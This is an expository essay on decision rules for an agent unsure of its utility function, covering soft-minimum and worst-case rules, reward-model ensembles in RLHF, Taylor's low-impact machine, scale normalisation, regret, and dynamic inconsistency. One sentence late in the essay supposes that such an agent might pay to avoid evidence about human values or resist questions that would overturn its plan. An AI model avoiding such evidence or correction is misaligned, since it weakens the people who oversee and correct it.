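The agent switches from Novel to Variant when t falls to about 63, and from Variant to Familiar when t falls to about 0.63. Variant is a sensible compromise over a wide range of t because its scores differ little.

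One can also read the formula as a game against an opponent who changes the weights to make the plan look bad. Let p be the agent's original weights and q the opponent's. The opponent minimises

Σ q_i·u_i(x) + t·Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i).

The second sum is the relative entropy of q with respect to p. It measures how far the new weights have moved from the old ones. It is zero when they are the same and positive otherwise. Each unit of it adds t to the expression the opponent is minimizing. To find the minimum, let Z = Σ p_i exp(−u_i(x)/t) and let q*_i = p_i exp(−u_i(x)/t)/Z. The expression then equals −t log Z plus t times the relative entropy of q with respect to q*. The opponent therefore does best by choosing q*, which makes the relative entropy term zero and leaves −t log Z, the soft minimum.

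For Novel at t = 100, the opponent raises the weight of u3 from 0.2 to about 0.40. This lowers the plan's average from 29 to 8.0, but the penalty for changing the weights adds 11.0, so the final score is 19.1. At t = 10 the penalty is so small that the opponent gives u3 more than 99.9 per cent of the weight.

Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced the same criterion to economics, under the name multiplier preferences, to model a decision-maker who has a best guess at a probability distribution but does not fully trust it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) places it in a family of rules called variational preferences. Each rule takes the minimum, over possible probability distributions, of the average plus a penalty for departing from the best guess. If every departure has an infinite penalty, the rule is the ordinary average. If the penalty is zero inside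 a set C and infinite outside it, the rule is maxmin expected utility. If the penalty is t times the relative entropy, the rule is the soft minimum.

Strzalecki proves that, when at least three states matter to the person's choices, the multiplier rules are the variational preferences that satisfy the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts have the same results in some states, those shared results should not affect how a person ranks the acts. The worst-case rule can violate it. For example, another plan might score 0 under u1 and u2 and, like Novel, −50 under u3. Novel is better under u1 and u2, but the worst-case rule ranks the plans equally because the lowest score of each is −50. If both plans scored 100 under u3 instead, the rule would rank Novel higher, because its lowest score would be 30 and the other plan's would be 0. The soft minimum ranks Novel higher in both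 cases, because the shared score adds the same term to both expectations.

Strzalecki also points out that t has to change with the units of utility. If someone multiplied every score in the example by ten, the agent would need a t ten times as large to make the same choices. Any recommended value of t therefore has to come with the utility scale it was chosen for.

The soft minimum also belongs to a second family. In *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) have the decision-maker compute an expected utility under each probability distribution she considers possible, apply a function φ to each result, and average. With candidate utilities in place of distributions, a plan x is worth Σ p_i φ(u_i(x)). A straight-line φ gives the ordinary average. A concave φ, which flattens as utility rises, gives low scores more influence than high ones,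 and Klibanoff and colleagues identify this with ambiguity aversion.

They show that adding the same amount of utility to every result is guaranteed not to change the person's choices only if φ is linear or exponential. The ambiguity-averse exponential form ranks plans exactly as the soft minimum does. With a logarithmic φ, by contrast, the person prefers a sure expected utility of 0.18 to an equal chance of 0.1 or 0.3, but adding 50 to all three numbers reverses her preference. This would be awkward for learned utility functions, whose zero points are usually arbitrary.

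Klibanoff and colleagues' main objection to the maxmin model is that its set C mixes beliefs with attitudes. A larger set may mean that the person knows less or that she is more cautious, and we can't tell which from her choices. In their model, the weights express her beliefs and φ expresses her attitude. Two designers could therefore agree on the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and know that they disagreed only about t. Klibanoff and colleagues also prove that maxmin is the limit of their model as ambiguity aversion grows without bound. The drawback here is that the agent again needs weights it is prepared to use, although it no longer has to trust them completely.

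### Combining reward models

When engineers train a language model against a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the language model. A coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Since a single reward model gives no indication of its own uncertainty, some engineers train several and combine their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, ask which single number should replace the scores when they disagree. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.)

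Suppose an opponent can change the distribution of the uncertain reward r, with a penalty of β times the relative entropy between the new distribution and the original. The worst-case expected reward, including the penalty, is −β log E[exp(−r/β)], which is the soft minimum with t = β. It approaches the average of the reward models' scores as β grows and their lowest score as β approaches zero. Another common rule, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, gives exactly the same value if the reward is normally distributed and the multiple is 1/(2β). A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead.

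The variance rule can be very inaccurate when the scores are not close to normal. For Novel at t = 100 it gives 20.4, close to the exact 19.1. At t = 10 it gives −57.5, but the exact figure is −33.9 and no candidate scores the plan below −50. Hahami and colleagues illustrate the same fault with ten reward models, eight of which give a suspect response a high score while two flag it. They still recommend the variance rule as the default for small groups of reward models. The exact formula tends to be too high when estimated from a few scores, and a single low score can dominate it when β is small. But the variance is also hard to estimate, with a relative error of about 71 per cent for five models.

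Hahami and colleagues' derivation explains how the existing rules are related, but it gives less support to any particular degree of caution. Setting the multiple at 1/(2β) requires the opponent's cost to use the same coefficient as the penalty on the language model. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal, and they set them equal for simplicity. They also derive an optimistic formula, β log E[exp(r/β)], from a Bayesian argument that treats a response as more likely to be optimal the higher its reward. At β = 100, this formula raises Novel's score from 29 to 36.3. The same algebra can produce a cautious or an optimistic rule, and the caution comes entirely from assuming an opponent.

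The full worst case is also in current use. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to a method that trains a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Each trained model still implies a reward for every response. The worst-case version trains several models, takes the lowest implied reward for each response, and derives the policy that does best on those rewards, subject to the usual penalty. This is the more pessimistic of the two methods in the earlier example of outcomes A and B, because it takes the minimum separately for each response.

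### Taylor's proposal for a low-impact machine

Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the worst-case rule as a way to build a machine that has little impact on the world. She would shift every candidate utility so that the expected result of shutting down immediately scores 0. The machine then acts only if its plan has an expected utility of at least 0 under every candidate. In the small example, if Familiar is what would happen anyway, we subtract 10 from every score. The lowest scores become 0, −1 and −60, and the machine leaves things as they are. If the set contains a function and its negative, any plan that raises one lowers the other, so the machine may only be able to shut down.

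To get useful work from the machine, Taylor suggests adding a small multiple ε of the expected value of some objective to the worst-case score. With u1 as the objective and ε = 0.3, Variant scores 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2 and Novel scores 0.3 × 50 − 60 = −45, so the machine picks Variant. This weakens the guarantee, because Variant lowers u3 by one point.

The machine can also learn about value without giving the candidates any weights. Taylor's example has two utility functions and three options.

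| Option | v1 | v2 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| x3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without further evidence, the worst-case rule picks the compromise, x3. Suppose the machine will first see one of two signals. If v1 is correct, it sees the first signal with a probability of 75 per cent, and if v2 is correct, it sees the second with the same probability. The policy of choosing x1 after the first signal and x2 after the second has an expected utility of 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 0 = 3.75 if v1 is correct, and the same if v2 is correct. Its worst case is therefore 3.75, which is better than the compromise.

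No other policy does better. If we gave v1 and v2 equal weight, the first signal would raise the weight of v1 to 0.75, and x1 would then average 3.75, against 3 for x3 and 1.25 for x2. The second signal would do the same for v2 and x2. So no policy can average more than 3.75 under equal weights, and a policy's worst case, the lower of its average scores under v1 and v2, can't exceed that average. This policy beats x3 as long as the signal is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

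However, the machine must commit to the policy before it sees the signal. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) distinguishes the plan with the best worst case before the evidence arrives from the action with the best worst case after a person has used the evidence to update every probability distribution in her set. In Taylor's example, the machine allows every weighting of v1 and v2. The first signal makes v2 less likely under almost any starting weights, but the updated set still includes weightings that strongly favour it. The lowest scores are still 0, 0 and 3, so a machine that decided after the signal would pick x3 and gain nothing from the evidence. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) describes a person in a similar position who must predict whether a quantity will be 0 or 1. She would predict 1 before making an observation, but she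 knows in advance that she would choose at random after it, whatever she observed.

A method in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) removes the conflict in this case. The agent finds the least favourable prior, the weights that make its best achievable average as low as possible, and updates those weights as evidence comes in. In Taylor's example, the weights start equal. After the first signal they become 0.75 and 0.25, so x1 scores 3.75 against 3 for x3, and the machine keeps to its policy. The weights depend on the options and the signal, so they could differ for another set of options, and they need not match anyone's beliefs about value.

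Taylor found a problem with learning that this method does not address. She wants the machine to calculate expected utilities using everything its designers know about the world. Otherwise it might accept a loss under one candidate in our world in exchange for a gain under the same candidate in another world it considers possible. But the more the machine already knows, the less a new signal may depend on which candidate is correct. If the first signal has the same probability c under both candidates, the policy scores 5c under v1 and 5(1 − c) under v2. The lower score is at most 2.5, so the machine goes back to x3. Taylor saw no clear way to restore learning without relaxing the safety guarantee.

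## How can utilities on different scales be compared?

A worst-case rule compares scores from different candidate utilities, and so far we have assumed that a point means the same under each. Utility functions don't guarantee this. People's choices, including their choices between lotteries, can show how large one difference in value is compared with another, but they don't fix the zero or the unit. Multiplying every score in a utility function by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, gives a function that describes exactly the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures.

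The lowest score across several functions does not survive these changes. Suppose two candidates, u and v, score two plans as follows.

| Plan | u | v | Lowest of u and v | 3v | Lowest of u and 3v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

The worst-case rule picks A when it uses v and B when 3v replaces v, although v and 3v express the same preferences. Adding 2 to v also switches the choice to B, because B's lowest score rises to 5. In the small example, adding 100 to every u3 score doesn't change how u3 ranks the plans, but the plans' lowest scores become 10, 12 and 30, so the rule switches from Familiar to Novel.

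An average is less fragile than the worst-case rule, because adding a constant to one candidate raises every plan's average equally. It still depends on the units. With equal weights, A and B tie at 4.5, and tripling v puts A ahead by 9.5 to 7.5. The same change switches the worst-case choice from A to B. Tripling v gives it more influence on the average, but here it also raises v's scores so high that they no longer set the minimum for either plan.

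### Fixing reference outcomes

The most direct remedy is to choose two outcomes and fix each one's score across all candidates. Preference-robust optimisation, a method for choosing when a person's preferences are only partly known, shows why a step like this is necessary. *Efficiently Computing the Quasiconcave Envelope with Incomplete Information* (2020) credits the method to Armbruster and Delage, who published it in 2015. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) describes their model as starting from the person's answers to pairwise comparisons and from general conditions on her utility function, such as that it rises with wealth, or rises more slowly as wealth grows. The method collects the functions that fit and picks the option whose lowest score across them is highest.

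None of these conditions restricts the scale. If a function fits, so does the same function minus any constant, so every option's worst case is minus infinity. Requiring every function to score one reference outcome 0 and a better one 1 rules out these shifted copies. But it also assumes that the gap between those outcomes matters equally under every candidate, which the person's choices can't confirm.

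Different reference outcomes can also give different units. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) illustrates this with utilitarianism, which adds up people's well-being, and prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each, and that utilitarianism counts years of life while prioritarianism counts their square roots. On both theories, saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so the value of saving one seems a natural common unit. If the women are 16, the gain for each is 25 − 16 = 9 utilitarian points or √25 − √16 = 1 prioritarian point, so one prioritarian point equals nine utilitarian points. If they are 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so one prioritarian point equals about 16.5 utilitarian points (the book rounds this to 18).

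Reference outcomes inside known territory are safer, because the candidates have to fit the same evidence there. If the candidates agree on the relative sizes of all differences in value there, any pair of outcomes from known territory gives the same unit. Otherwise the designer should at least avoid a pair that some candidate rates almost equal, since stretching that gap to a full point would magnify all of that candidate's other scores.

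A weaker convention scores the present state as zero under every candidate, as in Taylor's low-impact machine, but leaves the units free. This is enough to decide whether any plan is acceptable, because changing the units cannot turn a loss into a gain. The units do affect the choice when several plans improve on the present state under every candidate. If the scores of A and B are gains over the present state, tripling v still switches the choice from A to B. The convention also favours the present state even when it is bad, because a slight loss under one candidate is enough to block a change.

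### Scaling to the available options

The designer can instead set the scale from the available options. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available action as equally good under every moral theory, and the worst as equally bad. Here, that means rescaling each candidate utility so that its lowest-scoring plan gets 0 and its highest gets 1. Familiar, Variant and Novel then score 0, 0.08 and 1 under u1, 0, 0.1 and 1 under u2, and 1, 0.98 and 0 under u3. The plans' lowest scores are 0, 0.08 and 0, so the worst-case rule picks Variant.

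Adding a fourth plan, Ruin, changes which plan the rule picks. Ruin scores 10 under u1 and u2 and −590 under u3. It is no better than Familiar under any candidate, so nobody has a reason to take it. But it stretches the range of u3 from 60 points to 600, which makes Novel's harm look small and raises its rescaled score under u3 from 0 to 0.9. Novel's lowest score is now 0.9, against 0.08 for Variant, so the rule picks Novel even though nothing about Novel itself has changed.

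Scaling theories to the same range can also give an unlikely theory too much influence on an average. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has 99 per cent confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion lives saved. She has 1 per cent confidence in a theory on which lying is absolutely wrong. After scaling, a lie is as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first. If Sophie follows the weighted average, she should therefore not lie to a murderer at her door to save her family, even if her confidence in the second theory is only 0.000001 per cent.

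MacAskill and colleagues would equalise the variance of the scores, so that every theory has the same spread around its mean. They aim to give theories "equal say" when no fact settles how their units compare. One argument treats a theory's scores for n options as a point in n-dimensional space. Theories that score all options equally have no influence on the choice, and they form a straight line through that space. A theory's distance from this line is proportional to its standard deviation, so theories with equal variance are equally far from having no influence. This argument assumes ordinary Euclidean distance. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves that if distance means the largest difference on any single option, the same argument leads to equal ranges. The paper still favours variance, partly because a second argument, based on voting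 power, also supports it.

Both arguments concern averages, and equal variance does not give candidates equal influence on a minimum. Suppose one candidate scores 99 of a hundred options equally and the last far lower, while a second scores 99 equally and the last far higher. After we set each mean to 0 and each standard deviation to 1, the lowest score is about −9.9 under the first candidate and −0.1 under the second. MacAskill and colleagues treat equalising the means as optional because it cannot change how an average ranks the options, but a worst-case rule needs some way to set each candidate's zero. In the small example, if we equalise means and variances, the worst-case rule picks Variant, then switches to Novel when Ruin is added, just as it does when we scale to the range.

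Variance also depends on how the options are counted. MacAskill and colleagues give a four-option example in which two theories both have a variance of 54. Splitting one option into two identical versions raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2. They solve this by giving each option a size, so that the two versions share the size of the original, but someone then has to choose the sizes.

A designer could avoid the trouble with Ruin by setting the scale over all the decisions the agent might face. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* prefers this, partly because scaling within each decision can produce a cycle. Suppose theory R ranks Z above Y above X, S ranks X above Z above Y, and T ranks Y above X above Z, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. With only two options, scaling makes the gap between them the same size under every theory, so the average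 becomes a weighted vote in which Y beats X, Z beats Y, and X beats Z. Scaling within each decision also causes a problem for the worst-case rule. In a choice between Familiar and Novel alone, scaling to the range gives each plan a lowest score of 0, however bad Novel is under u3, so the rule ranks them equally.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer scaling within each decision, because nobody can survey every possible option well enough to compute a scale across all of them. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* points out that variance scaling and several other rules that avoid direct comparisons between theories sometimes recommend a bad sequence of choices. According to every theory the person takes seriously, that sequence has lower expected value than the opposite one.

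### Measuring in a common good

Another way to remove the units is to convert each score into an amount of something that every candidate values. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, do this with money. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sum that a person would find exactly as good if she received it for sure. Their decision-maker is unsure which of a set W of utility functions to use, so she values a lottery p at its lowest certainty equivalent:

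V(p) = inf over u in W of u⁻¹(E_p[u]).

The inverse function u⁻¹ turns expected utility back into a sum of dollars, called the certainty equivalent. Replacing u by 3u + 100 changes the expected utility and the utility of every sum of money in the same way, so the certainty equivalent stays the same. A person might think that an equal chance of nothing or 10,000 dollars is worth somewhere between 3,500 and 4,500 dollars. If she is cautious and goes by the lowest value, she will pay at most 3,500.

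Many people prefer 3,000 dollars for sure to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000. No single utility function allows both choices, because the second pair is the first with each chance cut to a quarter. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues use the model to reproduce this pattern with just two functions. The lowest certainty equivalent of the 80 per cent chance is about 2,904 dollars, so the person takes the sure 3,000. In the second pair, the lowest certainty equivalents are about 535 dollars for the chance of 4,000 and 530 dollars for the chance of 3,000, so the person takes the chance of 4,000.

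They prove that preferences have this form exactly when those preferences meet three basic conditions and a fourth called negative certainty independence. If a person prefers a lottery to a sure sum, mixing both with any third lottery in the same proportion must not reverse her preference. A sure sum can therefore lose its special appeal in a mixture but cannot gain any. The same rule results if a person who can't compare some lotteries completes her preferences by the principle "when in doubt, go with certainty". *Caution and Reference Effects* (2022) combines uncertainty about utility with caution to explain other behaviour, such as people's tendency to value things more once they own them.

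All the functions in this model agree that more money is better and differ only over risk. A sure sum therefore has the same value under each of them, and caution never affects it. The disagreement about Novel is different, because the candidates assign different values to a result that is certain. Applying the method to Novel would require finding, for each candidate, a sum of money that is as good or as bad as losing all privacy, and for some candidates there may be no such sum.

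Even when such sums exist, the result can depend on which good is used to compare the utilities. Suppose that 100 dollars is worth 1 point under u and 2 points under v, and that a day of leisure is worth 1 point under u and half a point under v. Measured in money, plan A is worth 400 dollars under u and 250 under v, while plan B is worth 600 under u and 150 under v, so the worst-case rule picks A. Measured in leisure, A is worth 4 days under u and 10 under v, while B is worth 6 days under both, so the rule picks B. Tripling v changes neither result, but the designer must still decide which good should have the same importance under every candidate.

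### Minimising the largest regret

A plan's regret under a candidate utility function is the gap between its score and the best score available under that candidate. The minimax regret rule picks the plan whose largest regret across the candidates is smallest. Each candidate's zero point doesn't affect the choice, because adding a constant to all of a candidate's scores leaves the gaps unchanged.

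| Plan | Regret under u1 | Regret under u2 | Regret under u3 | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Variant | 46 | 18 | 1 | 46 |
| Novel | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The rule picks Variant. If we halve every u3 score, Novel's largest regret drops to 30 and the rule picks Novel, so the rule still needs a common unit. Its choice can also depend on options nobody takes. If we keep the original scores and add a plan that scores 100 under u1 and −1,000 under u2 and u3, the regrets of Familiar and Variant under u1 rise to 90 and 86. Novel's largest regret stays at 60, so the rule picks Novel.

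Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use regret to decide which questions to ask a person about her values. The agent takes a series of actions, each of which affects the state it faces next. It knows only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It finds the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest, then asks her whether a particular reward is above the midpoint of its bounds. It favours questions about rewards that have wide bounds and come up often, either under its own policy or under the rival policy that makes its regret largest.

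On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, the agent found a provably optimal policy in fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8 per cent of the original uncertainty about rewards still unresolved. In a larger problem, allocating resources between two computer servers, it asked about only 12 per cent of the rewards, against 68 per cent for a similar method based on the worst-case rule. So an agent may need to settle only the few values that affect its choice.

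In these experiments, the agent had a common unit from the start because the program drew each reward from a fixed interval and answered the questions itself. When people answer the questions, Regan and Boutilier suggest recasting each one as a standard gamble, in which the person compares a guaranteed outcome with a lottery between a better and a worse one. The probability of the better outcome at which she is indifferent gives the guaranteed outcome's score, so the unit again comes from two reference outcomes.

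### What a single function still has to fix

A single utility function with built-in pessimism doesn't require taking a minimum across functions. Tripling all its scores, penalty included, or adding 100 to each leaves its choices unchanged. But if the designer builds it by averaging candidates, the candidates' units still affect the result. Tripling u3 in the small example changes the plans' averages to 14, 16 and 9, so the agent would prefer Variant to Novel before any penalty.

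A utility function learned on a single scale avoids the problem of comparing scales, but the designer must still decide how bad the unknown is relative to known goods. The penalty for each unit of distance from known territory determines how large a familiar gain would justify going one unit further.

The value given to entirely unfamiliar results also determines how much risk of reaching them the agent will accept. Suppose it can keep Familiar, worth 10, or try something that yields 12.4 if it works and an unfamiliar result if it fails. If unfamiliar results score −50, the agent will accept a chance of failure of up to about 3.8 per cent; if they score −500, only about 0.47 per cent. Judgements about familiar outcomes can give meaning to the 2.4-point gain, but they can't determine whether unfamiliar results should score −50 or −500.

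## Is it rational to decide by the worst case?

A common scale makes the worst-case rule usable, but doesn't show that anyone should use it. The rule deliberately departs from the usual standard of rational choice, which is to maximise expected utility with a single probability distribution. The argument for departing from that standard starts from choices that many people make and still defend after hearing the standard theory explained.

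### Ellsberg's urn

Besides the two-urn experiment, Ellsberg described a version with one urn. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person bets on the colour of one ball, choosing first between bets 1a and 1b, and then between 2a and 2b.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Lowest expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | $100 | $0 | $0 | $33.3 |
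| 1b | $0 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| 2a | $100 | $0 | $100 | $33.3 |
| 2b | $0 | $100 | $100 | $66.7 |

Most people choose 1a and 2b. Let p be the chance of black, so that the chance of yellow is 2/3 − p. If a person prefers 1a to 1b because it is more likely to pay, then p is less than 1/3. If she prefers 2b to 2a for the same reason, then 2/3 is greater than 1 − p, which makes p more than 1/3, so no single probability fits both choices.

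The choices break the sure-thing principle, one of the axioms from which Leonard Savage derived expected utility theory in 1954. Bets 1a and 1b pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, and so do 2a and 2b, so the payment for yellow shouldn't affect either choice. Without that payment, both choices are between 100 dollars on red and 100 dollars on black, so someone who picks red the first time should pick red again.

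The worst-case rule reproduces the common pattern, as the last column shows. It does so for any range of p that includes values above and below 1/3, though a narrower range makes the person less cautious. If p could be anything from 0 to 2/3, she would give up as much as 33 dollars to swap bet 1b for 1a. If p could only be between 0.3 and 0.37, she would give up about 3 dollars. The rule describes what people do, but they could still be making a mistake.

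### Soares's case against the rule

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, thinks they are. In 2014 he wrote a series of posts, ending with *Knightian uncertainty*. He was replying to a friend who said he followed the worst-case rule. The friend considers a coin whose chance of heads is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. One bet costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 on heads, and another has the same terms on tails. The friend refuses each bet alone, because at the worst odds it loses 6 cents on average. He accepts the two together, because they cost $1 and always pay $1.10.

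Soares first asks how much of this caution a Bayesian can show, that is, someone who uses a single probability distribution, updates it on evidence and maximises expected utility. She can refuse a bet because whoever offers it probably knows something she doesn't, or because each extra dollar matters less to her the more she has. Soares himself would refuse to stake a million dollars on heads for a return of $2,000,001, and would refuse the same bet on tails, but he would take both together for a guaranteed gain of one dollar.

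A Bayesian with odd enough beliefs or preferences can copy the worst-case rule exactly. Soares describes one agent who is certain that nature settles every ambiguity against him after he has bet, even when the coin has already landed. Another believes that each possible bias of the coin exists in a separate part of the world, and cares only about the part where his bet has the worst odds. Both maximise expected utility, and both choose as the friend does. Soares finds neither worth imitating, because the first would keep his belief whatever the evidence, and the second would give up any gain elsewhere for a small improvement in the part with the worst odds.

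He also denies that the rule makes people cautious. In his Game of Drawers, a person must open drawer A or drawer B without knowing which of two boxes they face.

| | Drawer A | Average of A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,300 | $3 | Gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99% lose $1,000, 1% gain $99,500 | $5 | Gain $10 |

Suppose the person has no probabilities for the boxes but trusts the odds inside them. Drawer A's lowest average is 3 dollars and drawer B's is 2, so the worst-case rule picks A and loses 1,000 dollars 99 times out of 100. A Bayesian would pick A only if she put more than five-sixths of her probability on Box 1, so she would pick B if she thought the boxes equally likely. The worst-case rule is cautious only about the uncertainty over boxes, because it uses the average within each box, however likely or large the losses are.

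Soares thinks caution belongs in the utility function. He imagines rolling a thousand-sided die and compares a certain 100 dollars with a gamble that costs him 898 dollars on a 1 and pays him 101 on any other roll. He would refuse the gamble, although its average is a tenth of a cent higher. (He gives the difference as a dollar, which is the total over a thousand rolls.) If the same figures were units of utility, he would take the gamble at once, because they would already include his dislike of losing. In his view, anyone who still hesitated would have assigned the wrong utilities to the outcomes.

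### What survives the objections

That last argument is strong when the agent knows its utility function. Here the agent doesn't know it, so someone would first have to write the steep losses into it, as with Armstrong's defence of averaging. Soares concedes a version of this at the end of *Knightian uncertainty*, where he says that people "happen to have misplaced all our utility labels" and may find the worst-case rule useful as a habit. He means that people deal in money, time and friendship instead of utility, and are overconfident. A machine with three candidate utilities is even less able than people are to measure outcomes in utility.

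The Game of Drawers does carry over. An agent that takes the worst case over candidate utilities can still accept a 99 per cent chance of an outcome that is a loss under every candidate, if a rare gain makes up for it on average under each of them. The agent therefore still needs sound estimates of what will happen. Soares's complaint that the choice of which uncertainty to guard against is arbitrary has less force here, because Knight's test gives a reason to take the worst case over whatever the agent has no reliable probabilities for. Reliability is a matter of degree, and two designers could draw the line in different places, but the weights on the candidates in the privacy story are well on the unreliable side.

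Soares would also ask the friend why he isn't rich, since always taking one of the two coin bets gains 5 cents a time on average. This average assumes that the coins' biases favour heads as often as tails. If every coin were biased against the bet taken, the loss would be 6 cents a time. Defenders of imprecise probabilities, who represent a person's beliefs by a set of distributions, object that the comparison assumes what is in dispute, because it judges performance by a single distribution. Sunstein similarly calls it arbitrary to treat possibilities as equally likely merely because one knows nothing about them. A record of bets on thousands of varied coins would settle the matter in Soares's favour, but there is no such record for a single choice about abolishing privacy.

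But accepting a set of distributions doesn't commit anyone to taking the minimum over it. Some defenders prefer the maximality rule, which excludes an option only if another is better under every distribution in the set. In the small example, no plan beats another under all three candidates, so the rule permits all of them, including Novel. It would still permit them all if Novel scored one point higher under every candidate. The agent must then choose on other grounds, such as a duty or a default. The rule accurately reflects the agent's ignorance, but it offers no protection unless those other grounds happen to be cautious.

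RogerDearnaley, in a different reply to Soares, agrees that risk and Knightian uncertainty are equivalent when a person accepts or rejects a single bet. With many options, though, the optimiser's curse applies, so the agent needs to know how unreliable each estimate is as well as its average. This supports shrinkage or a similar markdown, but it doesn't specifically support deciding by the worst case.

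The most direct defence of the worst-case rule comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought it reasonable only in special circumstances. In Sunstein's summary, the person has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains beyond what the rule guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst results of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of choosing between one option that yields either 100 dollars or being shot and another that yields either 50 dollars or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, few people would risk being shot for another 50 dollars. Gardiner adds that only realistic threats should count.

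In the small example, these conditions support only part of what the worst-case rule does. Novel's score of −50 may well be unacceptable, but Novel also scores 20 or 50 points higher than Familiar under the other two candidates, and the person might care a great deal about that gain. The rule also rejects Variant, whose worst score is 9, one point below Familiar's. That isn't a disaster, so Variant doesn't meet the last condition.

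### Wanting something else after learning more

Soares also objects that the worst-case rule can lead someone to refuse a very favourable bet. Suppose a tennis match is over, and a person knows only that her chance of picking the winner is either 0 or 1, depending on whom she picks. A bookmaker lets her bet on either player at odds of a billion to one in her favour. Her lowest possible chance of winning is 0 whichever player she picks, so according to Soares she would refuse the bet if she followed the rule.

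She can get around this by tossing a fair coin to decide whom to name. Her chance of winning is then one half whoever won the match, so she should accept. But once the coin has landed and she is about to name a player, her worst-case chance of winning is 0 again and she wants to withdraw, even though she has learned nothing about the match. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if it makes a plan, learns something the plan already allowed for, and then prefers to do something else.

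Ellsberg's urn shows the same thing with real information. Suppose the person will receive 100 dollars if the ball is yellow. If it isn't, someone will tell her so, and she will then choose red or black and receive 100 dollars if she is right. Planning to choose red amounts to choosing bet 2a, and planning to choose black amounts to choosing 2b.

| Plan if the ball isn't yellow | Lowest value before the draw | Lowest value after hearing "not yellow" |
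|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $33.3 | $33.3 |
| Bet on black | $66.7 | $0 |

At first she plans to bet on black, since black and yellow together make up exactly 60 of the 90 balls. Then she hears that the ball isn't yellow. If the urn holds k black balls, the chance of black is now k/(30 + k), which is between 0 and 2/3, and the chance of red is between 1/3 and 1. When she updates every distribution in her set, red has the better worst case, so she switches to red. She ends up with the equivalent of bet 2a, which she had ranked below 2b. If she foresees this, she will pay up to 33 dollars not to hear anything about the ball before she bets.

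Other people can profit from the inconsistency. In an example from the comments on Soares's posts, a fair coin decides whether a person wins on black or on yellow, which gives her exactly one chance in three before the toss. The coin picks yellow, and a casino employee offers to let her win on red instead. Her worst chance is now 0 on yellow and still one in three on red, so under the worst-case rule she would accept the swap and even pay for it. A suspicious person would wonder whether the employee knows that the urn holds mostly yellow balls. Suspicion may therefore lead someone to refuse a swap that she would accept under the worst-case rule, even though people often defend the rule by appealing to suspicion.

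For an agent that learns what people value, the fault is more serious than losing a few dollars. The agent might give up resources to avoid evidence about those values, or resist a question whose answer would lead it to abandon its own plan.

### Restricting the set, or keeping to the plan

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider showed in 2003 how to remove the inconsistency by restricting the sets of distributions a person may hold. They fix in advance what she could learn and when. Her set must then be "rectangular", which means that if she takes the probabilities of the news from one distribution in the set, and the probabilities that follow each piece of news from any others, the combined distribution is also in the set. She can update each distribution separately, and her later choices will match her plans.

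In the urn, the chance of "not yellow" runs from 1/3 to 1, and the chance of black after that news runs from 0 to 2/3. A rectangular set must include every combination of these chances. One combination rules out both yellow and black, which makes red certain, and another puts the chance of red at only 1/9, even though the person knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. The lowest value of bet 2b drops from 66.7 dollars to 0, while that of 2a stays at 33.3. She now plans to bet on red from the start and sticks to it. She is consistent, but she has lost the preference for 2b that made the worst-case rule attractive.

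The set also depends on the order in which news arrives, so a person who expected to hear about red first would need a different set. This works better for an investor who receives a known series of reports than for an agent exploring human values, because the agent can't list in advance everything people might tell it.

Alternatively, the agent can choose a complete policy before it learns anything and then follow it, as Taylor's low-impact machine does. In the urn example it bets on black, and in the tennis match it names whichever player the coin picks. One commenter on Soares's posts claimed that such an agent would just be a Bayesian, with no aversion to ambiguity. Another replied that the aversion remains wherever the agent can't hedge. If only the bet on heads is ever available, the best policy is still to refuse it.

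Both have a point. As in Taylor's example, the policy with the best worst case is often one that a Bayesian with the least favourable prior would choose. But that prior changes with the problem. The agent refuses the bet on heads as though the chance of heads were 0.4, and the bet on tails as though it were 0.6.

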